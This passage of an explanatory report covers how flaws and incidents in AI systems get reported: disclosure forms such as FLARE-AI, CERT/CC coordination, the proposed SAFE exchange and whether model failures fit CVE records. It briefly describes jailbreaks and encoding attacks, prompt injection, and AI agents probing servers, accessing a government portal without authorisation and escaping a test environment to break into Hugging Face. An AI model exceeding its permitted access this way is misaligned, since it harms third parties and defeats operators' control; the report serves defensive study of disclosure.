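| OpenAI (content reports) | OpenAI's | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | Any | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
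| Mozilla 0DIN | Any | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Any | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD | Any | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only CERT/CC's form has all three features and covers any developer's systems. However, the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to often did not know of the developers' own forms, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Part of the problem is therefore poor publicity, which would cost less to fix than creating a new institution.

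The table probably makes the system look better connected than it is. A "yes" under sharing means only that an organisation has a process for sharing reports, which it may rarely use. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. The OECD entry is a reporting framework that some governments use internally, and the public cannot submit reports through it. The survey dates from July 2025 to January 2026, before Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks.

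The forms also left out details that developers need. Someone can use Anthropic's Claude through a website, a direct connection for programmers or another company's product, and a flaw may appear in only one of these. Most forms identified the system only by the model's name. Recipients also wanted to know whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, because this affects how urgently they must act, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for this information.

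### How a report moves through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is a free, open-source web form that produces one report for many recipients. Between June and August 2025, its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine employees of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted detail. As a compromise, the form requires little information and shows further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant.

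Some of the changes were small but could affect whether people report. The designers renamed the "policy violations" field "potential policy violations" because the original label seemed to make finders admit to breaking the rules. They also added an "unknown" option for people who can't tell which model a product uses.

Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes the pharmacy's chatbot reveal another customer's prescriptions. The same phrase works on a chatbot that uses a different company's model. FLARE-AI first asks the researcher three yes-or-no questions:

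1. Has the flaw already caused harm? The researcher used only test accounts, so the answer is no.
2. Could someone with bad intent use it? Yes.
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic? No.

The form uses the first two answers to sort reports into incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. This report concerns a vulnerability, but it would concern a hazard if the chatbot were giving wrong doses and nobody had yet been harmed. The second question therefore separates hazards from vulnerabilities in practice, although Longpre and colleagues define the two terms identically.

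The researcher must then supply six pieces of information: an identifier for the reporter, the systems affected, the class of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. A fuller report can have up to 30 fields. It might record that the phrase worked in 14 of 50 attempts, list the steps to reproduce the leak and give a session number so the developer can find the conversation in its logs. The researcher can also state when they plan to publish.

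FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a machine-readable file that labels each item, such as the model's name or the severity, so that other software can recognise it. The design includes converters for the formats that CERT/CC, AVID and others use, so nobody has to retype the report.

Finally, the researcher chooses who should receive the report. FLARE-AI preselects the developers of the models named in it, along with suitable coordinators and databases, and the researcher can change the selection. Because the suggestions depend on what the researcher entered, FLARE-AI has no direct way to detect the same weakness in a third company's model that the researcher never tested.

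A human coordinator could close that gap. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI project, is a technical director at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC. In *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she says that people who report flaws are "not looking across all the vendors". FLARE-AI can send a report to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. CERT/CC's staff review the report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with other affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also publish a notice about the flaw.

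CERT/CC was coordinating reports of AI flaws before FLARE-AI existed. A 2025 notice by Christopher Cullen describes two jailbreaks, each found by a different person, that worked on several companies' models. CERT/CC notified the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 6 March, and DeepSeek's reply is dated 27 March. The notice lists DeepSeek as unaffected by the first jailbreak and its status for the second as unknown. Other companies changed their services to block the attack. This suggests that one coordinator can handle a transferable flaw and leave a public record of how each company responded, but it does not show that CERT/CC could do the same for thousands of reports.

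### Why FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally

FLARE-AI routes reports to the recipients that the finder picks and, by default, keeps no copy in a database of its own. A finder can also download a report without sending it to anyone. Longpre and colleagues wanted finders to keep control of their reports, and they wanted to connect the existing databases and coordinators without competing with them. A central store of unfixed flaws would also be an attractive target for attackers.

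These are good reasons for FLARE-AI not to keep reports, but it means the system can't show that 30 people have reported the same flaw or that one kind of failure is spreading across the industry. Security researchers in the consultation warned that many near-identical reports could flood the system, and they suggested software that compares reports by meaning. FLARE-AI has no earlier reports to compare new ones with, so each recipient would have to do this separately.

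FLARE-AI also covers only part of what the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would do. The Center would set a publication date and eventually inform the public. FLARE-AI collects the finder's planned publication date, but it doesn't negotiate the date or publish reports. If the finder sends a report only to developers and never publishes it, the public may not learn of the flaw. Also sending the report to CERT/CC or an open database makes publication more likely.

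The design may become more complicated. Longpre and colleagues also describe features that would let recipients search for reports, export them in bulk and send finders progress updates. These features would probably require somebody to store at least some of the reports.

### Reports involving illegal material

Evidence of a flaw can be illegal. The main case is child sexual abuse material, which image and video generators can produce. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing or submitting such an image may be an offence, even for someone who only meant to report it. A form that invites people to attach evidence could therefore expose them to prosecution and pass illegal images to every recipient. Of the 12 forms in the survey, only the AI Incident Database's included guidance on this, though Google directed people to a separate channel for illegal content.

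If a user answers yes to FLARE-AI's third question, the form blocks the report and directs the user to the appropriate authorities. The form also shows the warning if the user later categorizes the flaw as a harm to children or a human rights problem, in case they answered no by mistake.

Child safety organisations had recommended two separate reports. The first, with the prompts and images, would go to a specialist body such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children or the Internet Watch Foundation. The second, containing no illegal material, would go through FLARE-AI and state that a particular model had this flaw. Some experts also wanted to remove or limit free-text boxes, because a detailed description might count as distributing illegal content.

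FLARE-AI's simpler rule is more cautious, but it means the developer doesn't receive even a bare warning through FLARE-AI. For a flaw this serious, the second report seems worth having if lawyers can agree on what it may safely contain.

### Whether developers will receive reports and act on them

FLARE-AI opened as a public demonstration on 1 July 2026. According to Zhu and colleagues, it could then deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and connections to others were still in development. A finder could use it to write one good report but would still have to send most copies by hand. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the project as early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to take part.

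Nobody has yet published a measurement of FLARE-AI's effect. Longpre and colleagues leave for future research how it influences the number of people who report, how quickly recipients sort reports and how well organisations coordinate. So far, they have tested prototypes with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found earlier. These sessions exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the designers fixed, but did not show that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. The designers want ordinary users to report flaws too, but the people they consulted came from organisations with a professional interest in AI, mostly in North America and Europe.

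Easier reporting will not help much if recipients ignore the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) evidence of a jailbreak that produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He used the company's address for reporting problems with its models and received only an automated reply. A copy that FLARE-AI forwarded to the same inbox might have received the same response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies don't acknowledge reports because of the same fear of lawsuits that McGregor described.

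Recipients also have limited time. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* reports that specialists expect FLARE-AI to have difficulty filtering out irrelevant reports, and that it will need the backing of bodies with the authority to validate cases. If FLARE-AI makes reporting much easier, poor reports will probably increase along with good ones.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent clearinghouse that does more than forward reports. It would judge severity by a published standard, notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to fix the flaw. The companies would fund bounties for people who find flaws. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people jailbreak each model and how long its developer takes to respond. Those figures would put pressure on slow companies.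 FLARE-AI cannot do this unless it keeps records. The figures would also provide much of the missing evidence on repair times. But the clearinghouse would need money and expert staff, and companies would have to agree to let an outsider assess their failures.

### Flaws that a developer cannot quickly fix

Telling developers first makes the most sense when they can use the delay to write a fix. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Each could be right about different flaws. A filter might stop a particular trick within days, but a model's tendency to flatter its users may take much longer to remove.

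The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, draws a similar distinction (last updated August 2026). For a serious security vulnerability with a feasible fix, Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days. This group includes some severe safeguard failures, such as jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request. If Transluce thinks the vulnerability can transfer to other models, it may also tell other developers.

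For most other bad behaviour, including flattery, manipulation and poor responses to people in mental distress, Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers any advance warning. It considers whether they are likely to fix the flaw during the delay, and whether secrecy would protect the public or only stop people from choosing a safer product. For example, if the developer of the pharmacy chatbot can't correct its wrong doses for a year, parents are better off knowing now, and an attacker gains little from the news.

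This is a strong argument against a single rule for all flaws. However, it requires the finder to judge how quickly a developer could fix a flaw, which the developer usually knows better. A short private warning would let the developer correct a mistaken judgement with little harm to the public. Transluce reserves the right to skip even this warning if a company offers researchers no safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against them.

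## The case for confidential exchange among companies and governments

Coordinated disclosure works for flaws that outsiders find, but many failures happen inside a company, where only its own staff can read the logs. Supporters of confidential exchange argue that companies will share these failures more often, and sooner, if nobody can use the reports against them.

### Why a company might share only in confidence

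Suppose the pharmacy uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, to reorder stock. The agent tries several passwords on a supplier's server, fails to get in and stops. Other companies that run the same agent would want to know. But the pharmacy probably loses nothing by staying silent, while if it publishes the story, the supplier might sue, a rival chain might mention it to customers and a newspaper might write about a rogue AI.

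Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that breaches make headlines, but "an agent that probes a boundary and fails never gets published". The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news articles, so it would not capture the pharmacy's near miss, however many people contributed to the database.

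The fear of lawsuits that McGregor described is reasonable. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the risk of losing control of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The plaintiffs quote general remarks about the dangers by leading figures from all five companies. An incident report would be more specific than those remarks.

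The claim that confidentiality makes companies report sooner has less support. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review of 50 petabytes of data, and told the government on 10 September in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. OpenAI did not have to publish anything before warning the government, but the warning was still late. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, conceded that the company should have been much faster. He also said that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to hear immediately. An agreed deadline might therefore speed up reporting more than a promise of confidentiality would.

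Companies sometimes share such failures publicly as well as in confidence. OpenAI says it publishes a general account of what its review finds and lets each affected organisation decide whether to be named. But that review followed a serious, widely reported incident, and a company has much less reason to publish a near miss that nobody else noticed.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance's Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a detailed proposal for sharing such cases. NVIDIA launched the alliance on 27 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Contributors from Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat helped write the draft. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, opened it for public comment on 4 August.

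The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a system for organisations to report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would warn the organisations affected, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and recommend better ones. It would aim to learn from failures without assigning blame or enforcing rules.

Members would have to report an AI system that accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses, which might include the pharmacy agent's failed attempt. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that a belief that the environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report". This matters because companies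 often test agents in simulated networks, and a set-up mistake can let them reach a real one.

The draft sets these deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report:

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
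| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints |
| 90 days | Provide an update on the repair |

If the four-day limit ran from when a company identified an incident, OpenAI would have had to report the Australian breach by 4 September, even if it had found the breach on 31 August. The 30-day step also means SAFE is not entirely closed. But the exceptions are broad, and a company worried about a lawsuit could probably cite legal constraints for most serious incidents.

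Members would keep detailed evidence, including prompts, records of each tool the agent used, its permissions and passwords, human approvals, and the versions of the model and its safeguards. Reviewers would then examine the whole system around the model. According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), they would ask, for example, whether a cloud or testing partner had undermined a safeguard the company relied on.

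SAFE could publish reusable tests, rules for detecting an attack, recommended settings and guidance on responding to incidents. If an agent reached a real system by accident, SAFE might recommend blocking all outgoing network connections by default, limiting agents to a list of approved targets, and stopping them automatically when it was unclear whether they had permission to act. The pharmacy could adopt these measures without knowing whose agent caused the incident.

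The reporting rules mainly cover security. A chatbot that gives a parent the adult dose hasn't broken into or leaked anything, so the pharmacy would probably not have to report it. SAFE covers only events, so a researcher who finds a flaw before it causes an incident or a near miss would still need one of the reporting routes for flaws.

### Who would run SAFE, and who has joined

The Linux Foundation recommends independent governance, with representatives from across the AI industry and its customers, so that no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent security researchers and standards bodies could take part. Government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers". The same rules would apply to open and proprietary AI systems.

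On 2 September, the alliance moved from NVIDIA's leadership to the Linux Foundation. This reduces NVIDIA's control, but members still have commercial interests in what the alliance recommends. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* is mostly about security tools from NVIDIA and other members. A body that tells the industry which safeguards to adopt could steer buyers towards those tools. Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, also linked the alliance to talks in Washington about new AI laws and said that NVIDIA wanted "to get in front of this conversation". Legislators might reasonably wonder whether a voluntary scheme is partly meant to make a compulsory one look unnecessary.

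More than 100 companies had joined by October 2026, including Microsoft, Mistral and Dell. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Their absence is a serious gap, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused the incidents that prompted the proposal. Asked about OpenAI's absence, Weatherford said that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but didn't say whether OpenAI was one of them.

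SAFE apparently remained a draft in December 2026. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments. Nobody yet knows whether members would meet the deadlines or report near misses.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the proposed information-sharing centre

The four missing companies belong to a smaller exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models that also includes Amazon and Microsoft. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in such models.

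Six companies with similar models and their own security teams can exchange sensitive details that they wouldn't send to more than 100 organisations. Because many flaws transfer between models, a warning from one company could be useful to the others within hours. But the pharmacy and the companies that build products on these models are outside the group and depend on a member to pass the warning on.

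Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agreement works. If one member warned another and the second fixed its model, the public would probably never know. Longpre and colleagues, who began their survey after the agreement, noted a lack of evidence of sharing, which could mean that sharing is rare or that it is well hidden. The Forum could help to clarify this by publishing how many warnings its members exchange and how many lead to a fix, without describing any of them.

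The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader body, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks, hospitals and other sectors already have such centres, which collect and circulate their members' warnings about cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI version and share information about threats to AI security with operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies.

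The plan set no opening date for the centre. Until the centre has a record of handling reports, it shows only that the government favours this kind of exchange. The existing centres deal mostly with attacks by outsiders, which members can describe as something that happened to them. A company may be less willing to report that its own model misbehaved than that it was attacked.

### Gold Eagle

The US government has opened a different kind of exchange called Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software bugs that people find with AI, such as Copy Fail in the Linux kernel. The White House announced it on 14 July 2026, following an executive order that President Trump signed in June. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it.

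Gold Eagle, the White House's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, aims to stop organisations wasting resources "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities", according to an official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle checks whether each reported bug is real, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. Engineers from industry and government then work on fixes. Gold Eagle passes vulnerabilities to vendors through CERT/CC's VINCE platform.

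Gold Eagle wouldn't normally help someone who finds that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, it is also separate from the channels for reporting an attack in progress, and CISA tells people with ordinary software bugs to keep using VINCE directly. Gold Eagle is relevant to AI flaws mainly as a test of central triage. Unlike FLARE-AI, it can compare incoming reports in one place.

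*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts consider the government's promises overblown, though they think Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. One reason for doubt is that volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, often without the time or money to secure it, and they would still have to fix the bugs on a ranked list. At the Black Hat security conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", which amounts to accepting that many bugs will have to wait.

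The White House declined to name the participating companies, so outsiders can't tell which important software makers are missing or whether some receive warnings before others. Foreign companies might also hesitate to send details of unfixed bugs to a clearinghouse that the US military helps run.

### The law that protects companies when they share

The main US protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It shields companies from liability when they meet its conditions for sharing information about cyber threats and defences with the government or each other. It also limits regulators' use of the shared information in enforcement and gives companies some protection from antitrust law, which can penalise competitors for exchanging sensitive information.

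The Act was written for threats to the security of computer systems, so it would probably fit a prompt that makes the pharmacy's chatbot reveal prescriptions much better than it would fit the chatbot giving wrong doses. It also protects only the sharing of information, so a customer whose prescriptions leaked could still sue over the leak.

The Act expired at the start of October 2025, and Congress restored it about six weeks later. Later extensions moved its end date to 30 September 2026. The lawyers writing on Mondaq saw widespread support for a long-term renewal, but they advised companies to seek legal advice and consider other protections, such as contracts, in case the Act expired again or didn't cover their activities. A contract can require members of an exchange to keep information secret, but it generally can't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over documents. Short extensions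 also make it harder for a company to commit to years of sharing.

SAFE adds no formal legal protection. Julien Soriano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. An unsigned TinyFish commentary, *flight recorders without immunity*, expects companies to be reluctant. It quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the logs a member had kept for SAFE.

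A court could often demand those logs even without SAFE, but SAFE would increase the risk by requiring companies to keep more of them and to write an early account of what went wrong, possibly before they understood it. Soriano may be right about companies' willingness to share details of attacks on them, which security teams have done for years. But TinyFish's prediction seems more plausible for failures for which the company itself may be liable.

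Giving companies full immunity for breaches they report to the exchange would protect careless companies at the expense of the people they harmed. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself but still let them seek the original logs and sue over the harm.

### What outsiders lose

A closed exchange requires the public to trust the organisations whose failures it records. If SAFE or the Forum announced that its members had solved a problem, a buyer couldn't check which products had been affected or whether the fix worked. After a quiet year, the public couldn't tell whether the models had improved or members had stopped reporting. Regulators would have the same difficulty if they saw only what the members chose to show them.

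Outsiders also lose the chance to notice problems that members miss. A paediatrician might recognise a pattern in the wrong doses a chatbot gives that a security team would overlook. People harmed by a product may not learn that its maker had seen the problem before. Small developers would lack the shared record that McGregor wanted.

Members also have an incentive to read everything and report little, because each company benefits from its rivals' reports but bears the risk of writing its own. Weatherford conceded to Tech.eu that companies would ask whether sharing was in their own interest. Auditors could compare a sample of members' logs with the incidents they had reported, but members would have to give them access.

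### Confidential reports and public lessons

Aviation has a compromise between confidential and public reporting. NASA receives near-miss reports in confidence, removes identifying details, and publishes many of them in a database that anyone can search. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, doesn't hold the originals. People have filed more than a million reports.

SAFE's supporters cite NASA's system as their model, but they also draw on the flight recorder. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compares the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder because the software can log everything the agent does. Flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, whereas NASA's system relies on written accounts. NASA can remove a pilot's name from these fairly easily, but an agent's log may contain customers' data, passwords and details of a company's network, so it would take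 much more work to make safe to publish.

Anonymity is also harder in a small industry. An unnamed report about an airliner could come from any of the thousands of crews that fly that type, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. If SAFE published an account of a test agent that escaped and attacked a well-known AI company, many readers could guess the developer. SAFE could wait and publish several similar cases together, but companies would then learn of the problem later.

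SAFE's planned tests and recommended settings avoid some of these difficulties. A company can run a test on its own agent without knowing who failed it first. However, outsiders would receive the exchange's conclusions without the underlying cases, so, unlike users of NASA's database, they couldn't look for other patterns or judge whether a recommendation followed from the evidence.

Whether reports are secret or open is only one choice in designing a reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats the reporter's anonymity, the enforcement of reporting and what happens after a report as separate choices. Governments could therefore require reports of serious incidents while a separate, voluntary channel took reports of near misses in confidence. That channel could accept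 reports from employees as well as companies, as aviation does, so employees could report a near miss even if their manager preferred not to.

For the exchange to work, an organisation that members don't control should hold the reports. The Linux Foundation is more neutral than NVIDIA, but technology companies provide much of its funding. The holder could publish the number of reports of each kind, how long members took to warn those affected and, once it was safe, edited accounts of individual cases. Companies would still have some reason to fear being identified. But without at least the figures, outsiders couldn't tell a working exchange from one that members had stopped using.

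## Can a model's failure be recorded as a vulnerability?

A shared record of a failure is useful only if readers can recognise the failure, check it and tell when it has gone. For React2Shell, this required a CVE number, a list of versions and a fix. NVIDIA argues that this kind of record doesn't suit a trained model. Some researchers who do want a record of AI failures agree that the kind used for software would need major changes.

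### NVIDIA's case against CVE numbers for models

NVIDIA sorts the CVEs proposed for models into three groups. The first covers bugs in the software around the model. The second covers tampering, such as altered weights or poisoned training data, which NVIDIA would handle by checking where files came from. The third covers statistical behaviour that all models share, such as bias or memorising training data.

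NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which a visitor hides a command in text that a website passes straight to its database. The database runs the command as designed, so the website is at fault and any CVE number belongs to it.

For any proposed CVE number, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is unique to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. The exception is a model that an attacker poisoned during training, for example so that it mislabels any picture containing a hidden trigger. Users can identify that file and stop using it. The CVE Program's rules similarly let an authority treat a maliciously modified product as a vulnerability.

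NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this question. It sells AI products and releases its own models, which would rarely appear in CVE under its proposal. But it also makes AI frameworks, and vulnerabilities in those would still receive CVE numbers.

Other organisations take similar positions. OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to bugs in its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, even though OpenAI calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities" (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally does not reserve numbers for bugs on its own servers. The CVE Board oversees the CVE Program, and its AI working group told the board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). By contrast, Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for CVE to incorporate new standards for AI vulnerabilities. The company sells security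 products, so it also has a commercial interest.

Most AI companies' policies don't much help someone who finds a vulnerability in an AI system. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 64% had a channel for disclosing vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

NVIDIA's argument works well for some failures. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer security response centre (CIRCL), shows a CVE record for a prompt injection in GitLab, a platform for storing code. The record gives exact ranges of affected versions, so GitLab's customers can tell whether they need to update. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reported only one known NVD entry about a machine-learning model as of September 2022, and it too concerned a product, the spam filter in Proofpoint Email Protection.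 An attacker could copy the filter's behaviour and use the copy to get past it.

However, a model may be flawed even if, as NVIDIA observes, it "applies its parameters as trained". React also ran its code exactly as its programmers had written it. The comparison with SQL injection also has a weakness, because a website can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and visitors' text to the database separately, while a language model receives instructions and untrusted text together. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard list of types of software weakness. Its entry for prompt injection, reproduced in CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, notes that a model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious. The application's developer can limit the damage but may be unable to remove the cause.

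### Why a software record doesn't fit

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), earlier titled *Mind the Gap*, accepts part of NVIDIA's premise. It says that virtually all models have potential vulnerabilities, so there is little value in listing that fact again. But it concludes that AI needs its own reporting system to record which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, and in which systems. It argues that existing processes can't simply be adapted, and several features of AI models support this argument.

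**Outputs vary between runs.** A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the pharmacy's chatbot may give a parent the right dose once and the wrong dose the next. A single answer doesn't show how common the flaw is or that the developer has fixed it. Cattell and colleagues therefore argue that reports about models must meet a statistical standard. Bieringer and colleagues add that an attack may depend on the individual query, which could produce far more incidents than CVE's labour-intensive processes can handle.

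**Hosted models change without notice.** A website's owner can look up which version of React the site uses, but the company behind a hosted model can change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters while keeping the same public name. Bieringer and colleagues want an exact version identifier that even ordinary users can see. CVE's rules partly allow for this problem, because a record can identify a product by date and carry a tag for software that exists only as a hosted service. But the date shows only when the finder saw the failure, so the developer would have to say when that version was in use.

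**A model's failure may not be traceable to a line of code.** Davidson could point to the code that unpacked requests unsafely. But a wrong dose could come from poor training data, a reused model or a mistake in the training code, and it may be impossible to prove which. A CVE record doesn't have to identify a line of code, but without a known cause, other developers can't easily tell whether their models share the flaw. Bieringer and colleagues suggest reproducing the failure on a separate, public model. For example, if a strange string of text makes a private model repeat its training data, the finder could show the same effect on a public model without exposing the private one. This works only if the finder has correctly identified the cause.

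**A fix may be partial or break something else.** The chatbot's developer might correct the doses for one painkiller but leave those for another wrong, or make the chatbot refuse all questions about children's medicines. CVE's rules let an authority treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability. But a CVE record lists a product as affected, unaffected or unknown, and has no status for a failure that now happens half as often. Bieringer and colleagues propose that organisations collect harmful prompts and share them in batches, so developers can strengthen a model against many attacks at once.

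**Two prompts that make a model fail may show one flaw or two.** CVE counts two problems as separate if engineers could fix them independently. AVID's 2026 list includes 15 tests in which garak fed Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 text in different encodings, such as Morse code, Braille and Base64. These would look like one flaw if a single change to the model stopped all 15, but like separate flaws if Braille still worked after the developer blocked Morse code. Nobody can know until someone tries a fix. The list also has separate reports for Base16 and hexadecimal, which are two names for the same encoding.

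Software that compares reports by meaning could match two wordings of the same trick, but it might miss that tricks using Morse code and Braille exploit the same weakness. CVE's rules for doubtful cases don't fully solve the problem either. An authority should assign one number if it is unsure whether two issues can be fixed independently, but separate numbers if it is unsure whether two products share vulnerable code. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models might therefore get five numbers, and readers would need another way to learn that these were all one transferable flaw.

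**People disagree about what counts as wrong behaviour.** In an example from Bieringer and colleagues, a vision system that confuses red and green is much more dangerous in a self-driving car than in a supermarket checkout that identifies apples. The same model could therefore have a serious vulnerability in one product and a minor fault in another.

Under CVE's rules, whether a failure is a vulnerability can also depend on what the developer has promised. Getting past a detector normally counts as one only if the product explicitly claims to detect that specific pattern. If an authority that assigns CVE numbers applied this rule to jailbreaks, a developer could avoid receiving them by promising little. It could avoid flaw reports in the same way under Cattell and colleagues' model cards.

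Wrong doses would be hard to classify even in a system designed for AI. Bieringer and colleagues treat security incidents as fundamentally different from failures without an attacker, so their scheme would probably exclude wrong doses. But they also adopt an international standard that defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", and a wrong dose is inaccurate, so it could count as a failure of integrity.

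Under CVE's rules, an authority that can't decide after a reasonable effort whether an issue is a vulnerability should assign it a number so that people can discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. NVIDIA, by contrast, thinks such numbers add noise. In practice, though, the vendor often makes the first decision.

### Two failures, field by field

DB-GPT is an open-source tool for building AI applications that work with databases. Version 0.6.0 had a path-traversal bug, meaning that it accepted file paths from an attacker that it should have rejected. AVID copied the bug's CVE record as AVID-2026-R0010. The table compares the bug with the pharmacy chatbot's wrong doses.

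| Field | File deletion in DB-GPT | Wrong doses from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2024-10830 | None |
| Product and version | DB-GPT 0.6.0 | The pharmacy's chatbot, built on a hosted model that may change |
| Location of the fault | The `file_key` setting in the function that deletes files | Unknown |
| Type of weakness | CWE-22, path traversal | No obvious CWE entry |
| How to trigger it | Send a request that names any file on the server | Ask for a child's dose, perhaps many times |
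| What happens | The server deletes the file | The chatbot sometimes gives the adult dose |
| What an attacker needs | Network access, but no account or help from a victim | There is no attacker |
| Effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability | None, low and high | Arguably none |
| Severity score | 8.2 out of 10 | 0, if all three effects are "none" |

Every field for DB-GPT has a short, checkable answer. OSV's *Path Traversal in eosphoros-ai/db-gpt* (2025), a version of the record for security software, adds the exact revision of the code and the names that other databases use for the bug. A company can check automatically whether it runs version 0.6.0. But the record lists 0.6.0 as both the first and last affected version and gives no fixed version, so a cautious user of another version might still want to test theirs.

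The chatbot scores 0 because the formula gives no points to a bug that affects none of the three security properties, regardless of how many children become ill.

### What a usable record of the wrong doses needs

Suppose the pharmacy helps a researcher test the chatbot. The researcher asks for a four-year-old's dose of a painkiller 200 times, starting a new conversation each time, and receives the adult dose 10 times. A usable record might look like this:

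| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer's exact identifier and the dates of the test |
| Settings | Temperature (which controls randomness) of 0.7, web search off, the pharmacy's hidden instructions attached |
| Prompt | The exact question, asked in a new conversation each time |
| Definition of failure | A dose above the maximum for a four-year-old on the medicine's leaflet |
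| Judges | Two pharmacists, working separately |
| Trials | 200 |
| Failures | 10 |
| Failure rate | 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Evidence | All 200 answers, including the correct ones |

The interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed failure rate *p*, the number of trials *n* and a constant *z*, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

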